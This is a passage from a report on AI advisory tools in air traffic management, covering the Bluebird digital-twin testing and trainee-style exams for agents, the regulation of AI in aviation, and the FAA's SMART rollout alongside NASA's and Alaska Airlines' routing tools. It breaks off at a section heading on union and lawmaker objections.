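In the first case, the wider margin would change the recommendation. If the northbound aircraft is 4 miles beyond its last reported position, a 15-degree turn leaves only 4.2 miles of separation, but a 20-degree turn still leaves 6.5. The software can recommend the larger turn, so the controller doesn't have to do the calculation.

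Quarantining suspect data needs more care in a conflict tool than in a flight-plan queue. If the software drops a suspect aircraft from its calculations, it will treat the airspace around that aircraft as empty and may recommend turning another aircraft towards it. The suspect aircraft should therefore stay on the screen, and the tool should stop giving advice about anything nearby. The tool should also show that it has stopped, because a busy controller may take a missing recommendation to mean that there is no conflict.

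*A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025) proposes showing a confidence interval with each prediction, so users can adjust how much they rely on it. This could suit a traffic manager with an hour to decide. But showing people the automation's confidence brought no benefit in the experiments with uninhabited vehicles, and a confidence figure can be wrong if the model fails to detect that the traffic differs from its training data. Showing the age of a position or the number of unconfirmed flights is probably more useful, because the user can then see what to check.

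Warnings must also be rare enough for controllers to keep reading them. Suppose 50 flights enter a sector each hour, the software runs 20 checks on each, and each check gives a false warning once in 1,000 times. The controller will see about one false warning an hour. If developers tighten the limits until each check gives a false warning once in 100 times, the controller will see one about every six minutes and will soon learn to ignore them.

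## How is a system tested before it advises on live traffic?

Before controllers rely on a tool, the provider needs to know how it handles outdated aircraft positions or unfamiliar traffic. Providers normally test new software in stages, starting where mistakes can't hurt anyone. There is no single official list of stages, and programmes sometimes overlap them or go back a step, but the usual order is roughly this.

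| Stage | How it works | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past traffic | The software receives recorded radar tracks and flight plans | Poor forecasts, missed conflicts, crashes on odd data | What would have happened if someone had followed its advice |
| Simulation | The software's instructions move simulated aircraft | The effects of its choices over thousands of hours, including rare events | Problems that the simulator's designers did not include |
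| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Controllers use the tool, or judge its work, in simulated traffic | Whether people understand it, correct it and want it | How they will behave after years of use |
| Shadow mode | The software runs on live data, but its output has no effect on traffic | Faults in live data, slow responses, unfamiliar traffic | Whether controllers would follow the advice, and with what result |
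| Limited operation | Staff use the tool in a few places or at quiet times, with a fallback | Reliance and workload in real conditions | Rare failures, and conditions elsewhere |
| Wider use | More staff use it, in more places | Rare failures, and slow changes in skill and trust | How the same traffic would have gone without the tool |

### Recorded and simulated traffic

Replay is cheap and uses real traffic, but it can't show what would have happened if the controller had followed a recommendation that differed from the instruction actually given. Suppose a recording of the crossing example shows a controller turning the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left, and the software recommends 20 degrees. The recording only shows how the traffic moved after the 15-degree turn.

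Project Bluebird combines replayed traffic with simulation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's digital twin, a virtual copy of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Researchers choose one or more sectors to simulate and replay recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, an agent takes control of it, and the twin calculates its path from then on.

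This moves the gap to the sector boundary. If the agent hands over an aircraft 5 miles to the left of its recorded track, the recorded traffic in the next sector won't adjust. Researchers can avoid this by having people control the neighbouring sectors. In an early Bluebird trial that Karp and Iannotta describe in the magazine *Aerospace America*, an agent controlled historic traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's work. They also found faults in the twin that the researchers might have missed, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

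A simulator also has to reproduce the unpredictability of real traffic. Two crews given the same instruction to descend will follow different paths because their aircraft weights and airline procedures differ. The twin therefore uses a learned model to generate a range of plausible paths. It gives the agent a wind forecast but not the actual wind that the simulated aircraft meet. Its simulated pilots can also respond late or misunderstand. If every aircraft flew exactly as predicted, a learned agent could rely on that and leave margins too small for real traffic.

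Descents are the hardest part to predict. Pepper and colleagues compared their model's most likely path with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its predicted rate of descent was wrong by 566 feet a minute on average, compared with 1,009 for the performance model that the industry normally uses. Even so, an aircraft that descends 566 feet a minute more slowly than predicted will be more than 1,100 feet too high after two minutes. That is more than the vertical separation minimum, so testing a tool only on the most likely path is not enough for descents.

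A major advantage of simulation is the amount of traffic it can cover. The twin can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so one continuous run would cover roughly 438,000 hours of traffic in a year. If the agent never lost separation in that time, the researchers could be 95% confident that its rate was below about one loss in 146,000 hours. Watching one real sector around the clock for a year without a loss would rule out only rates above about one in 2,900 hours. However, the simulated result applies only to traffic that behaves as it does in the simulator.

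Automatic scoring can count losses of separation, fuel burned and instructions issued. Pepper and colleagues argue that such scoring can't capture the judgement of a trained controller, who weighs efficiency and orderliness differently depending on the situation. They therefore want qualified controllers to assess any agent as well.

### The trainee controllers' exam

NATS assesses its trainees in a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. UK law sets the course's objectives, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) groups them and adds detail. After a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for software and called the result Machine Basic Training.

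The trainees' course covers six areas of competence, and the software version grades four of them:

- safety, which includes keeping aircraft apart and using fail-safe techniques
- controlling, which covers the choice and timing of instructions
- planning, which covers how far the agent anticipates later traffic
- coordination, which covers delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed

The test leaves out communication and human factors. The agents send instructions through a software interface, so they never have to speak to a pilot or interpret a garbled reply.

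Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like but, like trainees, cannot see the exam exercises. An exam consists of three 30-minute simulated runs. An instructor watches the agent, scores each area on a four-step scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report justifying the scores. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and grades each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark. The assessor may excuse a small isolated error, but a repeated one will probably lead to a fail. An agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

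This depends on instructors grading the same performance similarly. To check, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 scenarios, some controlled by agents and others by human trainees. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly judges rank the same performances, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven instructors ranking at random would average about 0.14. Kendall's W uses only rankings, so it doesn't change if one instructor marks everyone harshly, but a measure that accounts for harsh marking gave a similar result.

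The instructors graded software about as consistently as they graded trainees, which is encouraging because an agent's style can look strange. The researchers call the agreement strong. At 0.64, it is well above chance, but two instructors could still disagree about a particular run, so it is sensible to have three runs and a separate assessor.

The researchers also had to check that the twin posed the same problems as the college's simulator, since a small difference in an aircraft's climb could remove a conflict that the exam was meant to contain. They replayed the instructions from trainees' exam logs in the twin, at the same moments, and compared the aircraft's paths with the originals. In the three exam exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 5 flight levels (500 feet) of their original paths.

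Instructors had suggested those limits, which are half the separation minimum. They are fairly loose, because two aircraft that each drifted 2.5 miles towards the other would use up the whole 5 miles. The average errors were much smaller, at most about a quarter of a mile sideways and 37 feet vertically. The researchers also checked that none of the aircraft outside the limits had created or removed a conflict. These results show that the twin is a good copy of the college simulator, but not how closely either one matches real traffic.

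### What the assessors decided

The first two agents to take the exam were Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which uses optimisation. Neither is a learned system, so their grades are weak evidence of how a learned system would perform. In the table, a pass means a satisfactory grade in that area.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
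| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The written reports were more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels, and one missed by so much that it affected two sectors above. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. The change that made Hawk detect conflicts sooner also raised its planning grade to a pass.

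Hawk clearly improved, but how much is uncertain. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones in August as in January. By August its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes, so those exercises were no longer a completely hidden test. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of its improvement carries over to other traffic.

Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, attributes one of the January failures to a lack of processing power and considers the underlying design sound. He says in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. This could well explain poor planning, but it is less clear that a faster computer would fix an agent's safety technique. Controllers can't wait for slow advice, so it was useful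 that the exam exposed the problem. A simulation that paused while the agent computed would have hidden it.

### Why software that kept aircraft apart failed on safety

In the exams that the assessors' safety comments describe, the agents failed because they did not always "ensure" separation, though neither lost it. The assessors use "ensure" to mean meeting NATS's fail-safe standard, which also allows for changes in the wind and slow responses from pilots.

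Suppose the pilot of an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 36,000 feet, and in four minutes the aircraft's track will cross that of another aircraft at 34,000 feet. The software predicts a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute. At that rate, the aircraft will reach 36,000 feet after three minutes and pass 2,000 feet above the other one, so the software clears it to climb all the way. But if the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, it will be at 34,000 feet when the tracks cross.

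A controller trained in the fail-safe technique would first clear the aircraft to 33,000 feet. It will then stay at least 1,000 feet below the other aircraft however slowly it climbs, even if its radio fails. The controller can let it continue climbing once the two have passed. The aircraft spends about three minutes in level flight at 33,000 feet, so software that rewards an efficient climb and checks only the expected path will rank the riskier instruction higher.

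The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation and one when it gave an unsafe instruction, then issued corrective headings. Falcon had several similar failures.

The exams were also too short for the absence of a loss of separation to mean much. Three half-hour runs without one can rule out only a rate above about two an hour, and a much lower rate would still be unacceptable. An instructor who examines the system's technique can find weaknesses in 90 minutes that a count of losses might take years to reveal. This is a good reason to keep people in the assessment, and it suggests that automatic tests should examine technique too. They could test each instruction again with a slow climb, a late response and a failed radio. Kent and colleagues propose to do this inside their agent Mallard, which has yet to take the exam.

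Even a full pass would not make an agent ready for live traffic. A human who passes the basic course goes on to advanced training and then must qualify on a particular sector. The exam also tests an agent working alone, whereas a recommendation tool works with a controller, who may correct its mistakes, miss them, or reject correct advice. Machine Basic Training doesn't measure any of this, so we can't judge from an agent's grades whether showing its reasoning would help.

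### Did the 2026 shadow trial take place?

Silicon UK reported in September 2023 that Bluebird aimed, as its next major step, to run agents on live traffic data and compare their decisions with those of controllers. People might then test the technology in operation for several years before any provider considered an automated system.

Karp and Iannotta describe the plan for 2026, in which an agent would receive live information about aircraft over the UK and send instructions to virtual copies of them in the digital twin. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers at Swanwick, the centre that handles the real flights. Data would flow only outwards from the operations room, so the agent's instructions could not reach real aircraft. The data link had to meet the UK's security standards for critical national infrastructure, and the equipment was due to be in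 place by Easter 2025.

The trial had not happened by January 2026. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still describes the "world's first live shadow trial" as an aim and says the twin's ability to handle live data is under development. Pepper and colleagues, writing in the same month, say a live feed already lets the twin reproduce current traffic. The two statements may describe different parts of the work, since a feed can exist before the twin is ready to use it in a trial.

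Later accounts don't report a trial either. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) described two awards but didn't mention a trial. In August, Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), written by a Bluebird researcher, said the project was still developing its assurance framework. In November, Procter and colleagues published controllers' reactions to the agents, but the reactions came from simulated exercises.

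The trial has therefore probably not taken place, or at least the partners have not published its results. Results from a trial in the autumn might not appear until 2027, so their absence doesn't prove that there was no trial. But Bluebird can't yet be cited as evidence that an AI agent can handle live UK traffic, even in shadow mode.

If the trial goes ahead, the virtual traffic will begin to differ from the real traffic as soon as the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone. After 15 minutes, the agent may be solving conflicts that never existed over London and may have avoided some of the real ones, so the results will need careful interpretation. Researchers could reset the virtual aircraft to their real positions at regular intervals, or compare only the first instruction for each conflict, but with either method they would learn less about how the agent's plans work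 out.

A disagreement between the agent and the controller doesn't show which was right. If the agent turns an aircraft 11 degrees and the controller turns it 15, both may be safe, and the smaller turn may be more efficient or merely leave a smaller safety margin. Independent controllers would have to judge a sample of such cases, preferably without knowing which solution came from the software.

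Shadow mode is probably most useful for finding practical faults, such as data that arrives too late, aircraft with missing flight plans, or traffic unlike anything in the training data. It can't show how people respond to the advice, because the controllers on duty never see it.

### The first live users

In limited operation, working controllers see the system's advice but may use it only in certain places, at certain times or for certain purposes. A provider can start with one sector, quiet hours or a single kind of recommendation, and keep the old system running beside the new one. The provider should also decide in advance what would make it stop, because a team that has spent years on a tool may excuse its early failures.

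The FAA's SMART software is to start with a pilot project at three major airports in the Washington area, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), although critics dispute whether it has been tested adequately. The software advises traffic managers, not controllers. Because the airports are busy, staff will soon discover whether its advice works under heavy demand, but a pilot at three neighbouring airports can't show how well it would work during a snowstorm in Denver.

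In autumn 2025, NATS assessed applicants for controller training using BLADE, a platform based on Bluebird's digital twin (NATS, 2026). This is less dangerous than advising on live traffic, because a fault could make an applicant's assessment unfair but couldn't cause a collision. The platform's success is useful evidence that the technology runs reliably outside the laboratory, but not that its agents give good advice.

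Assurance Platform's teaching example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, suggests how the stages of testing might fit together for conflict advice. It describes a hypothetical deployment in which a learned agent must pass Machine Basic Training before a supervised trial in one en-route sector in London. It lists several possible ways to make the agent's choices visible, including measuring how certain the agent is about what to do and testing how its choice changes when details of an aircraft change. These methods would need to be tested with controllers.

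### What regulators ask

A provider can't decide alone to move from one stage to the next. In the EU, Regulation 2017/373 requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their systems, and regulators can review a change before it goes live. The UK kept its own version of the regulation. Both apply whether or not a tool uses AI. But the established ways of showing that software is safe rely on a specification of what it should do in each situation. A learned system gets much of its behaviour from data, so checking its code line by line doesn't show how it will respond.

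The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, but they apply to air traffic management indirectly. Under Article 108, EU lawmakers must take these requirements into account when writing aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. A tool that proposes turns to resolve conflicts would almost certainly count as a safety component, but it is less clear whether software that only suggests delays would.

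Those requirements come close to addressing the central problem of how controllers rely on the system. Users must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee it must be able to disregard or override its advice and to stop the system, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

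EASA's draft proposal, NPA 2025-07, would translate these requirements into specifications for aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) describes the proposal as a general framework and reports that EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply that framework to each area of aviation. EASA's plan for this work covers the regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and controllers' licences. The summary of a paper that EASA (2026) presented in September mentions the first proposal but not the second.

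For now, EASA's most detailed advice is in its Concept Paper on AI. The second issue, which is advisory, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them and, according to EASA, systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. A proposed third issue, which EASA put out for a ten-week consultation, would add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. These additions are relevant because the TAPAS flow system used reinforcement learning, and "symbolic AI" might include a rule-based agent like Hawk.

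EASA's levels differ from those in the European ATM Master Plan. A system at the Master Plan's level 2 waits for the controller's approval before it acts, while one at EASA's Level 2 may act automatically under a person's oversight. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3, so calling them "level 2" without naming the scale could seriously understate their authority.

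The UK is outside the AI Act. Keane and colleagues describe the CAA's guidance on AI as a draft and expect it to develop similarly to EASA's. The CAA also recommends assurance cases, structured arguments that link a general claim about safety to specific evidence. Keane and colleagues are building one for the digital twin. Its main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, and each smaller claim beneath it needs supporting measurements. One of the smaller claims is about how well the twin reproduces the descents of 737-800s. Pepper and colleagues compared simulated and real descent times for these aircraft and found that the two distributions differed by 31.8 seconds on one standard measure. Regulators have not said how small that figure needs to be.

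In the United States, the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, first published in 2024, sets out the agency's approach but is not a regulation. It distinguishes between a model that stays fixed after release and one that keeps learning in use. A flow tool that engineers retrain each day fits neither category neatly, since it doesn't learn while running but staff may use a different model each morning. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, which helps keep responsibility with the people who build and use it.

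A joint group of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE is working on a more detailed industry standard for machine learning, and EASA has invited the group to present its work. Such a standard is voluntary unless a regulator makes it mandatory, but following one that regulators accept is often the simplest way to show that a product complies. In January 2026, Pepper and colleagues wrote that no detailed standard for machine learning in air traffic management had yet been published.

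| Source | Status | Explanation, human oversight and data |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK air traffic safety rules | Binding | Providers must assess the safety of a change, with or without AI |
| EU AI Act, requirements for high-risk systems | Binding law, but reaches air traffic through aviation rules | Output that users can interpret, people who can override it, and representative data |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Draft | Would turn the Act's requirements into aviation specifications |
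| EASA's Concept Paper, second issue | Advisory | Covers explainability, cooperation between people and AI, and evidence about learned models |
| EASA's Concept Paper, proposed third issue | Draft guidance | Extends the guidance to more techniques and higher automation |
| CAA's guidance on AI | Draft when Keane and colleagues wrote | Covers safety, transparency and fairness |
| FAA's roadmap | Advisory | Keeps responsibility with people and separates fixed models from those that keep learning |
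| EUROCAE and SAE standard | In preparation as of January 2026, and voluntary | Mainly concerns how developers build and check a learned model |

Regulators intend to cover conflict resolution and flow management. EASA slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation body, list both among the uses of AI in aviation. But basic questions about method are still open. Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether a regulator should approve an agent and the digital twin used to test it separately or together. If the same group builds both, an error in the twin's model of climbing aircraft could cause the agent to make mistakes that the test then fails to detect.

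It could also be easier to meet a requirement for explanation than to achieve its purpose. A developer can display the software's reasoning clearly and show that controllers understand it. In the Delft experiment, more people found the faulty aircraft when the display helped them trace it, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. A regulator who wants to know whether oversight works should therefore ask for simulations that contain known errors, and for a count of how many controllers caught with and without the explanation. Bluebird's twin already lets controllers take over individual aircraft and logs all events, so the project could run such a test before using live data.

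## What have systems in daily use shown?

Simulations with known errors can show what people catch in an exercise, but not how they treat a tool they have used every working day for years. Three American systems that recommend routes for real flights provide some evidence of this: NASA's rerouting software in Texas, Flyways at Alaska Airlines, and the FAA's SMART. They advise dispatchers and traffic managers, and none of them proposes turns to controllers resolving conflicts. Nearly all the published results come from the organisations that built, bought or run the systems.

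### Taking flights out of the queue in Texas

A thunderstorm near a large airport can block one departure route and leave the others open. Flights planned for the blocked route then wait on the ground, although some could leave sooner by another. Airlines and FAA staff normally negotiate route changes by voice, one flight at a time and without a shared view of the available routes, according to NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*.

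NASA developed its software with the FAA and three major airlines, and they used it in live operations for four years around Dallas-Fort Worth and Houston. The software predicts each flight's takeoff time and runway, and identifies flights that could take a different route. The airline's dispatcher and the FAA's staff see these flights on the same display. The dispatcher approves or declines each change, and the FAA must also agree, because a route that suits the airline may lead into airspace that is already full. The software carries the messages that the two sides would otherwise exchange by voice.

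NASA describes the FAA staff as controllers, but traffic managers normally arrange reroutes before take-off. The system includes machine-learning services, though NASA doesn't explain in its summary which steps depend on them.

In fiscal 2025, after the software had been in use for some time, it identified 3,870 candidate routes at the facility that handles traffic around Houston's airports, or about 11 a day. Airlines approved 62% of them, or about 2,400. Airline dispatchers judge what a route will cost their own airline, so this approval rate doesn't measure controllers' trust. NASA gives no equivalent figure for how often FAA staff refused.

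The 62% also does not show whether airlines declined the right candidates. A dispatcher might turn down a good reroute because the aircraft is already fuelled for the shorter route, and the software may have no data on fuel. A dispatcher might also decline because the storm seems likely to clear, even though the software may have more data on the storm.

NASA reports that each rerouted flight saved close to an hour of delay. That is the total for all the flights in the area. Suppose 20 aircraft are queuing behind a flight, leaving three minutes apart. If the flight switches to an open route, each of the 20 can leave three minutes earlier, which saves 60 minutes. The rerouted flight itself might save much less, or even arrive later because its new route is longer.

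An airline therefore has more reason to approve a reroute when many of the aircraft behind the rerouted flight are its own. United has most of the flights at Houston's main airport, so it would keep much of the benefit there. At an airport with many competing airlines, the airlines could approve a smaller share of the software's reroutes, even if the reroutes were just as good.

Another NASA figure suggests that many reroutes still faced obstacles after airlines approved them. NASA projects that the system would save about 1,800 hours of net delay a year if the ten largest US terminal areas used it. Yet if all 2,400 approved candidates at Houston had saved an hour each, that one facility would have exceeded the national projection. Perhaps many approved reroutes were never flown, because the FAA refused them or the weather improved first. Or perhaps the hour describes the more successful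 cases, and the "net" figure subtracts a lot of extra flying time. The number of reroutes actually flown would help explain the gap, but the summary doesn't give it.

The prediction results depend less on judgement, because everyone can see which runway an aircraft used and when it left. The software predicted the departure runway correctly more than 90% of the time. Its predicted departure times were more accurate than those of the FAA's existing flow system at every airport NASA evaluated, though NASA doesn't say by how much. This accuracy is useful to traffic managers because if the software predicts the wrong runway, it may put the flight in the wrong queue and could then propose a reroute that saves nothing.

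NASA is transferring the system to the FAA and the airlines. They still have to evaluate it further, connect it to their own systems and write procedures for it, so it is not yet a routine national service after four years of live use.

### What won over Alaska's dispatchers

Alaska Airlines has used Flyways since 2021, longer than any other airline. As Rose (2026) describes in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, its dispatchers work near Seattle-Tacoma airport at up to five screens each. Flyways combines information on traffic, weather and wind, predicts what will happen during each flight, and suggests routes that might be more efficient. The dispatcher can try out alternatives before choosing one. Air Space Intelligence, which built Flyways, worked closely with the airline from the start but hasn't published how the software arrives at its suggestions.

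The dispatchers were sceptical at first. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, says it took a while to convince them that Flyways was a decision aid and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". He says they came round fairly quickly once they saw results, which appeared almost immediately.

That resembles the Spanish traffic managers' trust in CASA, which also came from seeing it work. Dispatchers are well placed to learn this way because they plan many flights, see the outcome within hours, and can soon check the software's wind and delay predictions. A poor suggestion also usually wastes fuel or time. But they never see how the rejected route would have turned out, so they can judge the forecasts better than the choice of route.

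Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, says another difficulty was that users had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from displays of current conditions, and with Flyways they had to decide from a prediction. A dispatcher who sees clear skies on one screen and a predicted storm on another has to learn how often the prediction is right, and an explanation of one route would help little with that.

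Both accounts come from people with an interest in the system's success. Peyton is a manager, and Rose quotes no dispatcher who had doubts. The airline gives no acceptance rate, and nothing in the account shows whether dispatchers catch bad suggestions. Five years of use is better evidence, since an airline would probably have dropped a tool that its dispatchers ignored. Delta and United have since adopted the company's software too.

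The savings that Alaska claims are harder to assess. It says it saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The fuel figure is easy to believe, because at about 1,500 flights a day it comes to less than 2 gallons a flight. But it doesn't fit well with the hours. The FAA's results for SMART imply that a minute of flying uses about 8 gallons. At that rate, a million gallons corresponds to about 2,100 hours, while even 10,000 hours would save almost 5 million gallons. The figures would be much closer if the hours were a total since 2021 and only the fuel were annual.

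### SMART's first months

The FAA has hired the same company to do something similar for the whole country. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) reported in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* that three vendors were working on the project in May 2026, and that one participant said it was not aimed at safety-critical functions. On June 22, the agency announced that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence. The 12-year contract is worth about $875 million.

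The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes two linked systems. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will become the main system at the FAA's Command Center, which manages traffic flows nationally. SMART, an addition to FMDS, recommends changes to schedules and routes before aircraft depart. It uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty.

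In Senate testimony, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the aim was to treat the national airspace as a single system and balance demand across it before any flight takes off. According to the US public broadcaster NPR, he has also argued that the FAA should manage congestion instead of letting airlines schedule flights as they like. That would go further than suggesting a better route around a storm, because a schedule that reduces delays overall may still make one airline give up a popular departure time that another keeps.

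Airlines supported the project in public but were nervous about how fast it was moving. Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser, told *Aviation Week* that the agency's airline partners were warning that it was going too fast, a complaint the FAA seldom hears from industry. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, which quotes Fulton, adds that the FAA planned to use SMART only for traffic above 24,000 feet at first.

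Politico's *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (2026) reports that airline officials worried most about how deeply the SMART software would enter daily traffic management. Their concern eased in mid-September, when the FAA told them that SMART would have a limited role at first. It would suggest alternative routes, which would pass through existing systems without new procedures for controllers or airlines. These limits reassured the airlines before they had any results from the tool.

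The software began limited operation on September 21 around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main Washington-area airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" it and expected gradual improvement by the following summer, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Bedford said it would first be used for small changes to flight paths and for weather advice to the Command Center.

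Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. It therefore doesn't generate text with invented facts, but its predictions can still be wrong. The FAA and the company haven't published which models it uses or how it ranks routes.

### Who can refuse a recommendation

Several people handle a SMART recommendation before it affects a flight. The table combines Ryan's (2026) account in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* with the FAA's other descriptions.

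| Who receives it | What they do | How they can stop or change it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA specialists in Washington | Review every recommendation, around the clock | Decline to pass it on |
| Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia | Sends it to the facilities concerned | Presumably by holding it back, though the FAA's descriptions don't spell this out |
| Managers at the local facility | Decide whether to use it | Reject it |
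| The airline's dispatcher, if the flight needs a new plan | Files the new route | Decline it, if it is only a proposal |
| The controller | Keeps the aircraft separated | Turn the aircraft or change its level in flight |

Local facilities have the clearest power to refuse AI suggestions. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that facility leaders can accept or reject SMART's scheduling suggestions. A controller, by contrast, can undo part of a reroute to keep aircraft apart, but only after the flight has taken off at the time and with the fuel that the plan required.

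Having several reviewers doesn't necessarily provide several independent checks. Suppose each of the first three would catch half of the flawed recommendations. If they judged independently, only one flawed recommendation in eight would get past them. But if all three look at the same outdated storm forecast in SMART and it misleads the first, it will probably mislead the others. The local managers may also assume that Washington has already checked the weather. In the worst case, half of the flawed recommendations would get through, as if only one person had reviewed them.

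The later reviewers could add most by using knowledge the software lacks. A local manager might know that controllers in a sector are struggling with a new procedure, or that one of them is about to go home ill. Either would be a good reason to refuse a route that looks excellent from Washington. The FAA can learn from the refusal only if somebody records the reason.

Public descriptions of SMART are often unclear about who uses it. Some news reports describe it as a tool for air traffic controllers, but Buckendorf told KUNR that it is for traffic managers and that "the machine never makes a decision". The approval chain supports both of Buckendorf's claims. Controllers never see the recommendations, but they will handle the resulting traffic, so the recommendations still affect their work.

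### What the 180 reroutes can tell us

On November 10, the FAA reported that 180 flights had taken a different route with SMART's help since September, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each.

This comes to 30 hours of flying time and a little over 14,000 gallons of fuel in 50 days. Fewer than four flights a day were involved, in an area whose three airports handle well over a thousand, so the results rest on a small and specially selected group of flights. A cautious start would be expected to involve few flights, and the small number doesn't mean that a national system would save little.

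The announced figures don't include how many recommendations SMART made. If it made 200, reviewers accepted nearly all of them, which would raise the question of how carefully they were checking. If it made 2,000, they rejected more than nine in ten, which might mean that the software was often wrong or that reviewers distrusted good advice. Even with a full count of rejections, the accepted cases would also need to be reviewed.

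The saving is the difference in time between the route an aircraft flew and its original route, so someone has to estimate how long the original would have taken. The figures don't come with an explanation of how the FAA made this estimate. The method matters because software that picks the route with the shortest forecast time will tend to pick routes whose forecasts are too optimistic.

Suppose two routes would take the same time, and the forecast for each is equally likely to be five minutes too long or too short. One time in four, the forecast will be too long for the original route and too short for the alternative, so the alternative will look 10 minutes faster. If the software recommends a change only in those cases, every reroute will have a predicted saving of 10 minutes and a true saving of zero. Comparing the actual flight time with the forecast for the original route would still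 give a false saving of five minutes.

Some of SMART's savings are probably genuine, since real routes do differ. To measure them, the FAA would need a comparison group, such as similar flights that kept their original routes. Comparing delays before and after the launch wouldn't be enough, because a single event can cause far more delay than 180 reroutes save. On the day SMART started, for example, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre line, and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast.

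An average for the rerouted flights also leaves out any delay to other flights. If a flight saves 10 minutes by moving into a busier sector, two others may wait five minutes each. NASA's figures are meant to count delay across the whole area, which makes them more useful than SMART's, though harder to interpret.

In one of two more examples the FAA has given, SMART helped a flight from Tampa to Dallas save 42 minutes, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*. That is four times the average the FAA reported from the Washington trial, so it shows what the software might save in a good case rather than what it usually saves.

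Bedford gave the other example to a House subcommittee on December 1. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. Bedford said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm. The example illustrates why the FAA wants SMART, but it is not a demonstrated result, because SMART didn't prevent those diversions. The FAA could test the claim by giving SMART only the data available before the storm and checking what it recommends.

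### The 90-day evaluation

The FAA had planned to evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it more widely. Counting from September 21, only 50 days had passed when the November 10 announcement extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres, which manage high-altitude traffic across the country.

Officials have justified the expansion by saying that phased testing, staff training and assessments came first, according to Davis. Bedford also told the subcommittee that airlines and other users had asked to try the tool on routes outside the Washington area, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

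The users' request for wider use makes practical sense because a flight from Seattle to Washington crosses several centres, and its best chance of avoiding a storm may come a thousand miles before Washington. Wider use would also expose the software to more kinds of weather, so it might be a better test than another 40 days around three airports.

The FAA could have expanded in steps. If 11 centres had started in November and the other 11 in January, it could have compared the two groups during the same weeks, with the same storms and holidays. It gave up that comparison by including all 22 at once. Individual mistakes are also much harder to notice across 22 centres than in the original area, where staff could follow a few reroutes a day.

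The evaluation is still under way, but SMART's expansion no longer depends on it. On December 1, day 71, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating the tool with airlines, to help them file flight plans with better routes. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready for more centres. Bedford replied that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the work and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks.

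That answer is relevant to whether SMART could directly endanger an aircraft, but not to whether its recommendations are good. A tool that is completely separate from the radar screen can still send flights into a sector that has no room for them.

### What the union and lawmakers object to

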